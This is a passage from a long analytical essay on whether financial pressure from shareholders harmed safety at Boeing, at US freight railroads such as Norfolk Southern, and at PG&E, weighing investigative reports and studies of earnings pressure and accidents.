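People who blame shareholder-value management can argue that its damage outlasted the payouts. Boeing had sold the Wichita plant and dispersed some of its specialists, and it couldn't quickly reverse either decision. If it had kept more cash before 2019, it might have kept more of its experienced workers in 2020. This is plausible, but no one has traced the missing bolts to those decisions. Supporters of the argument should also say how long they expect the damage to last. If they count both an accident during the buybacks and one five years later as confirmation, the argument risks becoming impossible to disprove.

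A simpler explanation is that Boeing lost too many experienced workers and then increased production too quickly. Monthly 737 production rose from fewer than 10 jets at the height of the pandemic slowdown to between 30 and 38 before the accident. In 2022 Boeing hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme told the NTSB that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen over a decade from about half to 25 or 30 percent. Boeing's quality chief knew of no assessment of the risks this created, and by early 2023 experienced workers were reporting that the new ones needed more training.

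This explains the events of September 2023 better than any other account. But it is connected to the MAX crashes, because Boeing first stopped hiring and replacing workers when it cut production after them. It also doesn't explain why employees had been breaking the rules on removals since long before the pandemic. And management chose to speed up production with an inexperienced workforce, possibly under pressure to bring in cash.

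The remaining possibility is that the payouts stopped but the culture behind them didn't change. In 2009 Boeing told the FAA that it expected only "small" benefits from a formal safety management system, a structured way of finding and controlling hazards. The company agreed to adopt one in a 2015 settlement but had not fully extended it to the 737 line by the time of the blowout. Investigators asked 15 people who worked on the line about the system, and none could explain what it was.

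Yet most of the line workers who spoke to the investigators said they were comfortable taking concerns to their managers, which doesn't fit well with the panel's description of a fearful workforce. There is also no evidence that anyone suppressed a warning about the plug, whereas engineers had raised doubts about MCAS and colleagues had explained them away. Boeing had begun to review the problems with its removal process in June 2023, so it knew about the weakness and was acting on it, but too slowly.

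Old audit records would help separate these explanations. If employees failed to record removals just as often in the early 1990s, shareholder-value management didn't create the problem. If they started doing this only after Boeing changed its priorities, the case for lasting damage would be much stronger. The records may be hard to find, since the NTSB had to ask the FAA to keep audits for more than five years.

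Boeing could also compare crews by experience. If new employees were responsible for most of the missing records, inexperience would be the likely cause. If veterans skipped records as often, the culture or the confusing instruction would be more to blame. Airbus is another useful comparison because it also had to rebuild production after the pandemic.

It would help to know why someone closed the plug that evening. Boeing's quality chief first said she believed the crew preparing the aircraft to leave the factory had pushed it shut, but she later agreed that the interviews didn't identify who did. A message telling someone to close it so the aircraft could move on schedule would be good evidence of schedule pressure.

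The best evidence may come from the next few years. An independent group could ask Boeing's employees the same questions about reporting hazards every year, starting before the company resumes payouts to shareholders. If the answers improve as the workforce gains experience and stay good after payouts resume, that would support the staffing explanation. If they get worse when Boeing starts promising investors cash again, despite an experienced workforce, the financialization explanation will have passed a much better test than the one that began in 2019.

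## Freight railroads under activist investors

Boeing's executives adopted shareholder-value management without an investor revolt. At several North American freight railroads, activist investors bought stakes and campaigned openly for a particular executive and a cheaper way of running trains. The railroads therefore show more clearly how shareholders can change a safety-critical business. Researchers can also analyse thousands of railroad accidents, but only a handful of Boeing aircraft designs.

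### The operating ratio

A railroad's operating ratio is its operating costs divided by its revenue, so a lower ratio means more profit on each dollar of revenue. Suppose a railroad takes in $100 million a year and spends $30 million on staff, $18 million on locomotives and cars, and $25 million on fuel and everything else, so its ratio is 73 percent. It then moves the same freight in fewer, longer trains, lays off a fifth of its staff, saving $6 million a year, and gets rid of idle equipment that cost $5 million a year. Its ratio falls to 62 percent and its profit rises from $27 million to $38 million.

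The largest American freight railroads had the same average ratios, 73 percent in 2011 and 62 percent in 2021, according to *Freight Rail* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office.

Like return on net assets, the ratio can improve while profit falls. If the imaginary railroad stops serving customers who pay $10 million and cost $8 million to serve, its ratio improves again, to 60 percent, but its profit drops to $36 million. Spare crews and locomotives also worsen the ratio every year, even if the railroad occasionally has a serious need for them.

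Precision scheduled railroading (PSR) is the best-known method of lowering the ratio. Railroads used to hold a train until enough loaded cars had arrived. Under PSR, trains run on fixed schedules, and the railroad tries to send each car with fewer stops in yards, where workers sort cars into new trains. A car that spends less time waiting can carry more loads in a year, so the railroad needs fewer cars, locomotives, yards and workers. PSR has no agreed definition, but railroads, unions and customers mentioned staff cuts, longer trains and fewer assets when GAO asked them what it involved.

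### How investors spread the model

The railroad executive E. Hunter Harrison gets the credit for developing precision scheduled railroading (PSR), which Canadian National adopted in 1998. In 2011 Bill Ackman's hedge fund, Pershing Square, bought a large stake in Canadian Pacific and campaigned to put Harrison in charge. The company's chief executive resigned hours before the shareholders' meeting in May 2012, and Harrison soon took over.

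Paul Hilal, who had worked on that campaign, later founded his own fund, Mantle Ridge. In 2017 it persuaded CSX, a railroad in the eastern United States, to hire Harrison as chief executive. He died that December, but CSX kept his methods. Union Pacific adopted PSR in 2018, and Kansas City Southern and Norfolk Southern followed in 2019. No investor had to win a shareholder vote at these three, probably because their managers had seen what happened at the other two.

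In 2024 Ancora, an investment firm, tried to replace Norfolk Southern's chief executive, Alan Shaw, and to lower the railroad's operating ratio. Shaw argued for keeping more workers through downturns so that service wouldn't collapse when traffic returned. In May shareholders elected three of Ancora's nominees to the board, too few to remove him. The board dismissed him in September over a relationship with the company's chief lawyer.

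Ancora ran this campaign a year after a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The accident was expected to cost the railroad more than $1 billion, according to Axios' *Overheating bearing blamed for Norfolk Southern derailment in Ohio* (2024). Even after the derailment, an investor could evidently win board seats by promising a lower operating ratio. But Ancora also criticised how Shaw had handled the derailment, so the campaign wasn't simply a contest between money and safety.

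The average operating ratio fell from just under 88 percent in 1990 to 73 percent in 2010, before Pershing Square bought into Canadian Pacific, so activists cannot be credited or blamed for the whole decline.

### Fewer workers, longer trains

The seven largest railroads employed nearly 159,000 people in the United States in 2011 and slightly under 115,000 in 2021, a fall of 28 percent. CSX and Norfolk Southern each cut 39 percent. The steepest cuts, nearly 40 percent, were among the workers who maintain locomotives and cars. Some of the job cuts reflected weaker demand, because freight traffic, measured in ton-miles (one ton carried one mile), fell by about 11 percent. But freight traffic per employee rose by about 24 percent.

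No public figures cover train length across the industry, but some railroads gave GAO their own. At one, the average train grew from 5,250 feet in 2011 to about 7,000 feet in 2021. At another, the share of trains longer than 10,000 feet (nearly two miles) rose from under 3 percent to over 25 percent in four years.

Greg Regan, a union leader, told Congress that railroads pursuing low operating ratios had "stripped rail networks of their physical and human capital" (Regan (2023)). Investment did fall, from $16.7 billion in 2015 to $10.2 billion in 2021, but the 2015 figure was probably unusually high because railroads were installing an automatic braking system that the law required.

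Unions and government inspectors told GAO that conductors were now doing safety checks that mechanics used to do, with less training and not enough time. One union representative said a railroad had cut classroom training for new engineers and conductors from 18 weeks to six. Some inspectors reported finding more broken wheels and similar defects where railroads had put off maintenance.

The railroads replied that PSR had either improved safety or made no difference. They argued that workers have fewer chances to make a mistake when a car passes through fewer yards, and that a steady schedule makes their work more predictable. They also said that longer trains mean fewer trains, which leaves fewer opportunities for derailments and collisions at road crossings. One railroad admitted that derailments had risen while its employees were getting used to PSR, but said its record was now better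 than before.

### What the accident figures show

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, told GAO that its data were "inconclusive". Accidents per million train-miles rose and fell at every large railroad between 2011 and 2021, and the agency found no statistically significant link between these changes and when each railroad adopted PSR, though it had seen short-term increases in some places. It also warned that maintenance problems may take time to become serious enough to cause an accident, so any harm might not have shown up yet.

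Train-miles are an awkward denominator for accident rates when train lengths change, because longer trains can raise the rate without causing more accidents. *Relationship between train length and accident causes and rates* (Schafer and Barkan, 2008) divides accidents into those that depend on the number of cars in a train and those that depend on the miles trains travel. Accidents caused by broken wheels belong in the first group. Suppose a railroad runs two million train-miles a year with 50-car trains and has four such accidents, a rate of two per million train-miles. If it switches to 100-car trains, it needs only one million train-miles to move the same cars the same distance. It should still have four broken-wheel accidents, but the rate doubles to four per million.

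A fairer comparison is between the number of derailments when the same freight moves in longer trains and in shorter ones. Madsen, Dillon and colleagues tried to make this comparison in *The Relationship between Freight Train Length and the Risk of Derailment* (*Risk Analysis*, 2024). They knew the length of every train that derailed but not of the trains that arrived safely, so they estimated those lengths from collisions in which a driver tried to beat a train across a road crossing. Drivers usually can't see how long the train is, so its length probably has little effect on whether a collision happens. The trains in these collisions should therefore be close to a random sample of all trains.

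Madsen and colleagues compared 1,073 main-line derailments from 2013 to 2022 with 1,585 crossing collisions in the same counties and years, controlling for track quality, railroad and several other factors. One 100-car train had 11 percent higher odds of derailing than two 50-car trains combined, and one 200-car train had 24 percent higher odds than four 50-car trains. If drivers are more likely to try to beat a long train to a crossing, the method would understate the danger. Madsen told Scientific American that derailments are uncommon, so the extra risk is small in absolute terms.

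The result is much less certain than the paper's summary suggests. In the paper's model, the odds that a train derails rise with its length raised to the power of 1.15. If that exponent were exactly 1, a train twice as long would be twice as likely to derail, which would cancel out the benefit of running half as many. The case against long trains therefore depends on the exponent being greater than 1. The results table gives a standard error of 0.10, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.95 to 1.35. For 100-car trains, the odds could be anywhere from 3 percent lower to 27 percent higher, whereas the paper reports a range of 10 to 12 percent higher. The study is therefore only weak evidence that moving the same freight in long trains causes more derailments, although it is strong evidence that a long train is more likely to derail than a short one.

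The National Academies' *Long Freight Trains* (2024), a report Congress requested, looked at derailments that long trains might make more likely. The main concern is "manifest" trains, which mix loaded and empty cars of many types. When the front of such a train brakes, the cars behind push into it and can force a car's wheels over the rail. When the locomotives pull hard on a curve, the train tends to straighten and can drag a light car off the track. The brake signal also travels from car to car as a change in air pressure, so the rear brakes later than the front.

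Railroads can reduce these forces by placing heavy and light cars carefully and putting extra locomotives in the middle of the train. Peter Swan, who co-wrote the report, said that long trains "aren't inherently dangerous" but can be if railroads don't plan how to put them together, according to Transport Topics' *Long Trains Pose Derailment Danger, Report Says*.

The committee counted main-line derailments caused by how railroads assembled or handled trains and divided them by ton-miles, the weight of the trains multiplied by the distance they travelled, which avoids the problem with train-miles. The combined rate for the four largest American railroads fell from about 0.009 per billion ton-miles in 2005 to 0.004 in 2016, then rose to about 0.018 in 2020. At each of the four, the rate was higher in years when trains had more cars. The relationship was strongest at Norfolk Southern, which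 also had 11 of the 16 highest annual rates.

This is the best evidence that longer trains have made one kind of accident more common, but it is a correlation between yearly averages. Anything else that changed in those years, such as crews' experience, could have contributed. The timing is also imperfect, because the rate fell in 2021 even as the average train grew from about 72 cars to about 90.

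The committee asked the railroads for data so it could analyze individual trains. The railroads set conditions that made this impossible, including that they approve the committee's methods in advance (National Academies). They may have had commercial reasons, but their claim that long trains are safe deserves little credit while they withhold the best evidence.

Both studies cover only main lines, which favours the railroads' critics, because if PSR prevents accidents by reducing handling, the improvement should be in the yards. Madsen and colleagues started with roughly 14,000 derailments from the federal database but kept only 2,906, partly because so many of the others happened in yards and sidings. A full test of PSR would have to include yard and siding derailments.

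### East Palestine

On the evening of 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern train of about 150 cars derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, a small town near the Pennsylvania border. Thirty-eight cars left the track, 11 of them tank cars carrying hazardous materials. Nobody died, but more than 2,000 residents had to leave their homes.

The train derailed because a wheel bearing overheated until its axle failed, according to NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024). About 20 miles earlier, with the bearing already on fire, the train had passed a trackside detector for hot bearings at Salem, Ohio. The detector measured only 103 degrees above the air temperature and sent a low-priority alert to an analyst in an office, according to Salem News' *NTSB draft report concludes hot wheel bearing caused derailment, vent-and-burn unnecessary* (2024).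 The crew got no warning until the next detector, in East Palestine. They began to brake, but too late to prevent the derailment.

The NTSB blamed the late warning on the difficulty of measuring the temperature inside a bearing, the distance between detectors, and Norfolk Southern's procedures. The railroad was free to decide the last two itself. No federal rule required detectors, and each railroad set its own alarm temperatures, as Roll Call's *NTSB says bad sensor, poor response worsened East Palestine wreck* (2024) reported.

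Three older tank cars broke open and their contents caught fire, heating five other cars that contained vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make plastic. Norfolk Southern and its contractors feared that the vinyl chloride was polymerising, a chemical reaction that could have made the tanks explode. Three days after the derailment, the local official in charge agreed to let them blow the tanks open and burn the contents, which sent a huge black cloud over the town.

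The NTSB found that the burn was unnecessary. Experts at the scene from OxyVinyls, which made the chemical, advised that no such reaction was taking place, but the railroad disregarded them. The railroad had rejected three other ways of removing the chemical and started planning the burn soon after the derailment. The official had based his decision on "incomplete and misleading information" from Norfolk Southern and its contractors.

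Commercial pressure could explain some of this. More detectors cost money, and burning the chemical probably let the railroad reopen its line sooner. But the NTSB did not list PSR, staff cuts or train length among the causes it announced. A bearing is about as likely to fail in a short train as in a long one, though more cars may derail behind it in a long one. Cuts to maintenance staff are a more plausible link, if a mechanic with more time would have noticed the bad bearing. Testing that would require the car's inspection records and evidence that the fault was visible before the trip. East Palestine is good evidence that Norfolk Southern's warning system was inadequate, but without that information it is much weaker evidence that investors' demands were the reason.

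### Regulation and the Union Pacific merger

No federal rule covers how railroads assemble long trains, so regulators have little power over it. In 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) required the largest railroads to adopt programmes for reducing risk, but the railroads don't have to analyse a major change to their operations before making it. The programmes are confidential, and the FRA checks whether each one has the required parts but not whether its analysis is sound. The National Academies' committee recommended closing these gaps and training auditors to judge the programmes' quality.

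After the East Palestine derailment, Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio introduced the Railway Safety Act, which would have led to rules on train length. The bill lapsed in January 2025 without passing. In April 2024, the FRA finished a rule that generally requires two crew members on each train, which limits railroads' ability to cut staff by shrinking crews.

In July 2025 Union Pacific agreed to buy Norfolk Southern, which would create the first coast-to-coast railroad in the United States. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates the industry's economics and reviews its mergers, rejected the companies' first application as incomplete in January 2026. The merger would make railroad safety harder to study, because there would be one fewer large railroad to compare.

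### BNSF as a comparison

The most useful comparison is with BNSF, the only one of the seven Class I railroads that does not report using precision scheduled railroading (PSR). Berkshire Hathaway owns all of BNSF, so an activist can't buy a stake in the railroad. BNSF cut its workforce by only 9 percent between 2011 and 2021, against 39 percent at CSX and Norfolk Southern. This suggests that outside investors substantially affected staffing, though the railroads also carry different freight in different regions.

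But BNSF's derailments from poor train assembly and handling also rose as its trains grew. The danger seems to come from long trains, whoever owns the railroad, and a railroad can run them without adopting PSR. The National Academies' committee couldn't tell whether PSR was the main reason trains had grown.

Shareholders' influence is much easier to document at the railroads than at Boeing, because investors publicly demanded a change of management and got it. But the evidence linking that change to accidents is weaker than the evidence on the 737 MAX. The House committee had minutes in which Boeing employees discussed the cost of describing MCAS as a new function. No comparable evidence has emerged that railroad managers accepted a known danger to meet an operating ratio target.

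## Pacific Gas and Electric's dividends, grid maintenance and wildfires

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies gas and electricity to much of northern and central California, and its parent's shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange. Unlike the railroads, PG&E has admitted in court that its neglect killed people, pleading guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that began when a worn hook broke on one of its power lines. A federal judge and a county prosecutor have accused it of neglecting its equipment for profit, even though regulators decide what it can charge.

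### How a regulated utility makes money

Most households can't choose who owns the wires to their home, so a regulator sets the price. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) does this for most of PG&E's business, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission sets the charges for high-voltage transmission lines. According to the CPUC, a large utility asks it to approve funding every three years in a "general rate case". Other parties dispute the utility's plans, and the CPUC decides which programmes customers should pay for.

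The resulting rates cover the utility's expected running costs, including maintenance, and give it a return on the money it has invested in pipes, wires and other equipment. Maintenance earns no return, but if the company spends less on it than expected, it can generally keep the difference until the next rate case.

If a regulator allows a utility $100 million a year for maintenance and the utility spends only $90 million, it keeps an extra $30 million before tax over three years. If the neglected equipment then needs replacing for $200 million, and the regulator allows a 7 percent return on that investment, the utility earns another $14 million in the first year. The utility therefore profits from both neglecting the equipment and replacing it, unless it causes a disaster first. Regulators let companies keep savings to encourage efficiency, but savings from skipping an inspection and from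 doing it more cheaply look much the same in the accounts.

The Butte County District Attorney's *The Camp Fire Public Report* (2020) gives a smaller example. PG&E could repair a part for $1,000, which would come out of its profit, or replace it for $10,000 and charge customers $10,500. Long (2020), a consumer group's lawyer, attached the whole report to *Comments of The Utility Reform Network on the Request for Safety Certification*, which argued that PG&E didn't deserve a state safety certificate.

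### The San Bruno explosion

On 9 September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The CPUC hired Overland Consulting to compare what PG&E collected from customers for gas safety with what it spent. According to a press report that Valdez (2012) reposted, the auditors found that PG&E had diverted more than $100 million over 15 years to other purposes, including profit and executives' bonuses. They said the low priority PG&E gave pipeline safety in the three years before the explosion was "well outside industry practice".

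Overland later examined the smaller pipes that carry gas to homes. It found that PG&E had collected more than $50 million for these pipes between 1999 and 2010 but hadn't spent it on them, according to KPBS's *Audit* (2013). The auditors couldn't say exactly where the money had gone. According to an audit figure cited in a critical opinion column in the Manteca Bulletin, PG&E earned 12.7 percent on its gas business from 2003 to 2010, when the regulator had authorised 11.3 percent. The higher return would help explain where the money went.

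Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* seriously challenges Overland's audit of the large pipelines. The economic consultancy compared 12 years of PG&E's spending on them with the authorised amounts and found that PG&E had spent at least that much. It also criticised Overland's methods. The disagreement matters for the claim that PG&E pocketed customers' money, but it matters less for safety, because a company can spend its whole budget and still neglect the most dangerous pipe.

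The criminal trial produced better evidence about safety. PG&E had bought many of its older pipelines from other companies and had few records of them, so it used "assumed values" instead of finding the real ones. It also inspected them by the cheapest method, which couldn't detect flaws that would have needed immediate and expensive repairs. A federal jury convicted the company of felonies over its inspections and record-keeping, and the court put it on probation.

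### The hook that started the Camp Fire

Early on 8 November 2018, in a strong wind, a hook broke on a PG&E transmission tower in the Feather River Canyon. A live cable touched the steel tower, and molten metal fell into dry brush. Within an hour and a half the fire had reached the town of Paradise, seven miles away. It killed 85 people and destroyed 18,804 buildings, according to UPI (2019). (Prosecutors brought 84 manslaughter charges because they counted only people who died of injuries from the fire itself.)

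Another company had built the line between 1919 and 1921, and PG&E bought it in 1930. The C-shaped iron hook was 15/16 of an inch thick and held up about 143 pounds of cable and insulators. As the wind rocked the hook, the edge of the hole it hung from cut into the metal. By the time the hook broke, the cut was about 14/16 of an inch deep. An engineer calculated that that depth was consistent with 97 years of rubbing.

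PG&E had known for decades that these hooks wore out. Its laboratory tested worn hooks from a related line in 1987, and the company told inspectors to look for the problem. Someone had also bolted new plates to the tower because the original holes had worn, but PG&E had no record of it. In 2018 one of its scientists examined worn plates from another line and estimated that they would last 97 to 100 years. According to the Butte County District Attorney, nobody circulated the finding or ordered checks of the older hooks.

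The company had meanwhile reduced the inspections its own rules required on the line:

| Rules from | On the ground | By helicopter | Climbing the towers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Once a year | Twice a year | 5 percent of towers each year |
| 1995 | Every two years | Every two years | Only after a specific problem |
| 2005 | Every five years | In the other years | Only after a specific problem |

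Inspectors also spent less time on each tower. A helicopter patrol of the line took about 10 hours in 2001 and 3.2 hours in 2011. In 2018 one inspector covered 1,708 structures on this line and five others in 5.7 hours, or 12 seconds per structure, including the flight to the next one. PG&E's inspectors said they couldn't have seen the worn hooks from the air, but the prosecutors' investigators photographed similar wear from a helicopter after the fire.

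The 2014 ground inspection, the last before the fire, shows how cost targets could affect this work. PG&E's finance staff allowed 89.5 hours for it, based on the same time per tower whether the tower stood by a Central Valley road or on a steep canyon trail. The workers billed 121 hours, and a secretary then moved some of those hours to other jobs to bring the total down to 91. Supervisors' bonuses depended partly on keeping to the inspection budget. The inspection report also lists six towers that had been gone since December 2012.

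These records show that a cost target reached the people doing the safety work, a link nobody has established for the single sensor on the 737 MAX. They don't prove that a longer inspection would have caught the hook. In September 2018 PG&E had crews climb about 80 towers, mostly on another section of the line, and the crews missed defects that more careful inspections found a few months later.

Prosecutors had an interest in making PG&E look bad, since they were asking for the maximum fine. But KQED (2019) reported that investigators at the CPUC, which would have had reason to play down failures it should have noticed, also blamed years of inadequate inspection and maintenance.

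### How PG&E ranked its risks

From 2014, PG&E gave proposed replacement projects separate scores from 1 to 10,000 for safety, reliability and the environment, then ranked the projects by their totals. The reliability score depended largely on how many customers would lose power, and the Camp Fire line had only one dedicated customer, a power station.

One project would have replaced the temporary wooden poles that stood in for the six lost towers. PG&E's staff thought the poles could fail within a season, but they gave the project the lowest possible score, 1, for both safety and the environment, and 178 for reliability. The poles stood in a canyon known for its winds, in the middle of a historic drought, but the staff reasoned that the poles would fall only in heavy rain, when a wildfire was impossible.

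Another project on the same line, which would have replaced insulators on ten towers, scored 581. Prosecutors concluded that staff had manipulated the scores, and they argue that the project's real purpose was to let PG&E charge customers for about $800,000 it had already spent on a cancelled plan. Emails support their account of the motive, but the engineer who wrote them told investigators he had lied in them to get necessary work done.

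The ranking also had a simpler flaw. Managers chose projects partly from the problems that inspectors reported, but no one inspected the hooks closely enough to report any wear, so PG&E had no plans to replace them through 2022. A company can defer maintenance for a long time this way, because cheaper inspections find fewer faults and managers can take the lack of reported faults as a sign that those inspections are good enough.

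PG&E earns a return on new equipment, so it is still strange that it kept a 97-year-old hook. It wasn't short of money for transmission, since its capital spending there rose from $406 million in 2007 to $1.12 billion in 2016. But it spent much of this where a power cut would affect more people. The maintenance budget, by contrast, was under pressure. In 2016 a finance manager wrote of "Expense reduction pressures being pushed down on Transmission Operations".

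PG&E pleaded guilty in June 2020 to the 84 manslaughter counts and one count of unlawfully causing a fire. The maximum basic fines came to $890,000. Prosecutors charged no individuals, and complained that PG&E often couldn't tell them who had made a decision or why. KPBS reported that the company said it valued public safety above all else. By pleading guilty, PG&E admitted criminal negligence, but the statement that it had a "corporate culture of elevating profits over safety" came from the prosecutors.

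### Judge Alsup and the dividends

William Alsup, the federal judge supervising PG&E's probation, said at a hearing in April 2019 that "PG&E pumped out $4.5 billion in dividends" while neglecting its tree-trimming budget, according to KQED's *Judge*. By comparison, PG&E put the cost of its drought-related tree work, which was on top of routine trimming, at $190 million in 2016 and $208 million in 2017.

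Judge Alsup barred PG&E from resuming dividends until it met its targets for reducing wildfire risk, which included clearing about 375,000 trees in 2019. He had first proposed much stricter conditions, which PG&E said could cost more than $150 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Tells PG&E to Hold Dividends to Pay to Help Reduce Wildfire* (2019). A year later he wrote that PG&E had "cheated on maintenance of its grid" for years to "enlarge dividends, bonuses, and political contributions." He counted at least 108 deaths in fires PG&E had started over three years. The company had stepped up its removal of dangerous trees by then, but he thought it had made "only a small dent" in the backlog, according to SFBay's *Judge orders PG&E to keep all equipment records, hire tree inspection crew*.

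His comparison fits the fires that began when trees fell on power lines, including several in 2017, but it fits the Camp Fire less well. Checking and replacing old hooks would have cost very little next to $4.5 billion, so PG&E could easily have afforded both that work and its dividend. A department's attempt to save 30 hours on an inspection explains the fire better than a shortage of money after paying shareholders.

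Stopping the dividends didn't quickly make PG&E's grid safe. In October 2019, while the company was bankrupt and paying no dividends, another of its transmission lines started the Kincade Fire, which burned 78,000 acres. Alsup expected PG&E to need years to catch up on its maintenance. Boeing's safety problems also persisted after it stopped buying back shares.

### The case for PG&E

Utilities are constantly building, and they fund much of the work by selling shares and borrowing. Many investors buy utility shares for the dividends. If PG&E paid none, they would probably demand a higher return in some other form, and customers would pay for it. This is a good argument for giving investors a normal return, but not for increasing it by skipping maintenance that customers have already paid for.

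Regulators approved PG&E's budgets, as its defenders can also point out, but approval didn't ensure that the company did the work it had budgeted for. PG&E would list projects to justify higher rates and later drop some of them because of low risk scores. California also let each utility write its own inspection procedures, so regulators depended on the company's word, much as the FAA depended on Boeing's employees. In 2012 a consultancy praised PG&E's inspection manual as comprehensive but hadn't checked whether anyone followed it.

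The climate is a stronger defence. Three of California's five worst recorded droughts have come since 2001, and Paradise had no measurable rain between 1 June 2018 and the day of the fire. In 2017 PG&E also blamed forestry practices and local land-use policies that let people build in dangerous places. These conditions help explain why one broken hook killed so many people. But PG&E had considered wildfire one of its main risks since 2006, and winds like those before the fire blew through the canyon about 20 times a year. Worse droughts should have led it to inspect the line more often.

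### Fires under other owners

Utilities under several kinds of ownership have been linked to wildfires. PacifiCorp, a utility in the western United States, belongs to Berkshire Hathaway and has no public shareholders of its own, but an Oregon jury found it grossly negligent over fires in 2020. Los Angeles's water and power department belongs to the city and pays no dividends to investors, but the Getty Fire of 2019 began when a branch hit one of its lines. Hawaiian Electric, whose parent company is publicly traded, was blamed for the fire that destroyed Lahaina in 2023.

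These cases show that utilities without a stock-market listing can start fires too, but not whether listed utilities start more. Finding out would require comparing fires per mile of line in similarly dry and windy country, along with how much each owner spends on inspection. A branch blown onto a wire is also weaker evidence of neglect than a hook that had been wearing away for a century.

### PG&E's record since the fires

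In 2021 PG&E introduced fast-trip settings, which cut the power within a fraction of a second when something touches a line, and began burying lines on a large scale. It had buried more than 1,210 miles by the end of 2025, which it reported was its third consecutive year without a major wildfire caused by its equipment. As of 20 October 2025, fires large enough to report to the CPUC were down more than 35 percent from a year earlier, to the lowest level since records began in 2015, according to Webull's *PG&E (PCG) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

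The figures are encouraging, but they come from the company, and the weather may explain much of a single year's fall. A few years without a major fire is also a short time compared with how long the hook took to break. The state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety approved PG&E's wildfire plan for 2025 but listed 15 areas for further improvement (*Energy Safety Approves 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan Update for Pacific Gas and*, 2024).

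PG&E's incentives haven't changed much. Burying a line makes the grid safer, and because it is a capital investment, it also earns a return. The company plans $73 billion of capital spending through 2030 and expects its earnings per share to grow by at least 9 percent a year. It also aims to cut non-fuel operating and maintenance costs by 2 percent a year. These savings contributed 5 cents a share to core earnings in the third quarter of 2025, which totaled 50 cents a share according to MarketBeat's *Pacific Gas & Electric Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The savings may come from harmless efficiencies, but investors can't tell from the earnings figure whether they do.

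PG&E resumed its ordinary dividend in late 2023, at one cent a share per quarter. It currently plans to pay for the $73 billion without selling new shares, so in 2026 it still needs to keep much of its profit and has little room for payouts like those Alsup criticised.

### Neglect that builds up slowly

The hook that started the Camp Fire wore by less than a hundredth of an inch a year on average. At that rate, it would have lost less than a twentieth of an inch in four years, so a manager in charge of the line for that long could have cut inspections the whole time without any visible harm. This makes neglect harder to notice in a power grid than in a new aircraft, whose design flaws may show up within months.

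The neglect of the line is also hard to blame on any one generation of managers. PG&E never made a proper inventory of the line's parts after buying it in 1930, long before shareholder-value management became popular. Later, under pressure to cut costs, the company dropped inspections that might have caught the problem. Regulators reviewed PG&E's spending plans throughout this period, but the company's surviving records, which go back to 2001, show no routine climbing inspection of the tower where the hook broke.

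## What studies across many firms find about financial pressure and safety

Investigators examined the records of Boeing, Norfolk Southern and PG&E because each company had had a disaster. Studies of hundreds of firms also include those that had none, but they mostly count more common events, such as workplace injuries and product recalls, because disasters are too rare to study this way.

These studies also help separate three pressures that writers on Boeing tend to treat as one: being listed on a stock exchange, being short of cash, and having to meet a near-term target. A company can face any of these without the others. A family firm that owes its bank too much is short of cash but has no public shareholders. From 2016 to 2018 Boeing was listed and had promised investors higher margins, but it had plenty of cash. In 2020 it was borrowing to get through the pandemic.

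### Meeting an earnings forecast

Stock analysts publish forecasts of each company's earnings, and investors can react badly to even a small miss. eBay's share price fell 22 percent when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 were one cent below the forecast, according to the accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

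In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) examined whether workers get hurt more often when managers are trying to avoid missing earnings forecasts. They compared companies that met or barely beat their forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably, using injury records that the US workplace-safety regulator collected from 2002 to 2011. The sample had 35,350 yearly records from workplaces belonging to 868 companies, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

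About one worker in 24 was hurt each year at companies that only just met their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*. The injury rate was thus about 12 percent higher at the companies that only just met their forecasts, and the researchers estimated the difference at 5 to 15 percent after allowing for other differences between the companies.

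The companies that just met their forecasts had the worst injury record. If bad management or a lack of money explained the injuries, we would expect the companies that missed their forecasts to have the worst record. Among the companies that just met their forecasts, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and where each employee was producing more.

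The main weakness is that Caskey and Ozel had to infer pressure from whether a company's earnings landed on the forecast. Some companies land there by luck, and the comparison group includes companies that cut safety spending but missed anyway. Both errors probably make the effect look smaller than it is. But a late rush of orders could also lift a weak year's earnings to the forecast and exhaust the workers without any manager thinking about the forecast.

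The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with a lot of government contracts. Boeing has strong unions and the federal government is its largest customer, so the average effect may overstate how much a tight forecast affected Boeing's workers. But union bargaining over factory safety doesn't necessarily protect passengers.

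BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's study of accidents at 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. An accident was 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its goal, and least likely when it was doing much better or much worse than in the recent past.

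### Running short of cash

An earlier study of airlines found a simpler pattern, in which higher profit margins were followed by fewer accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the yearly accidents of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins the year before. Using the earlier year's margin matters because accidents are expensive and can themselves lower the margin in the year they happen. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

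That estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from about 14 percent fewer accidents to slightly more. The relationship was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which makes it harder to explain the relationship by saying that some airlines had managers who were good at both profit and safety. But it seemed to come mainly from the smaller airlines. At the largest, profitability had no clear effect on accidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the FAA may watch them more closely.

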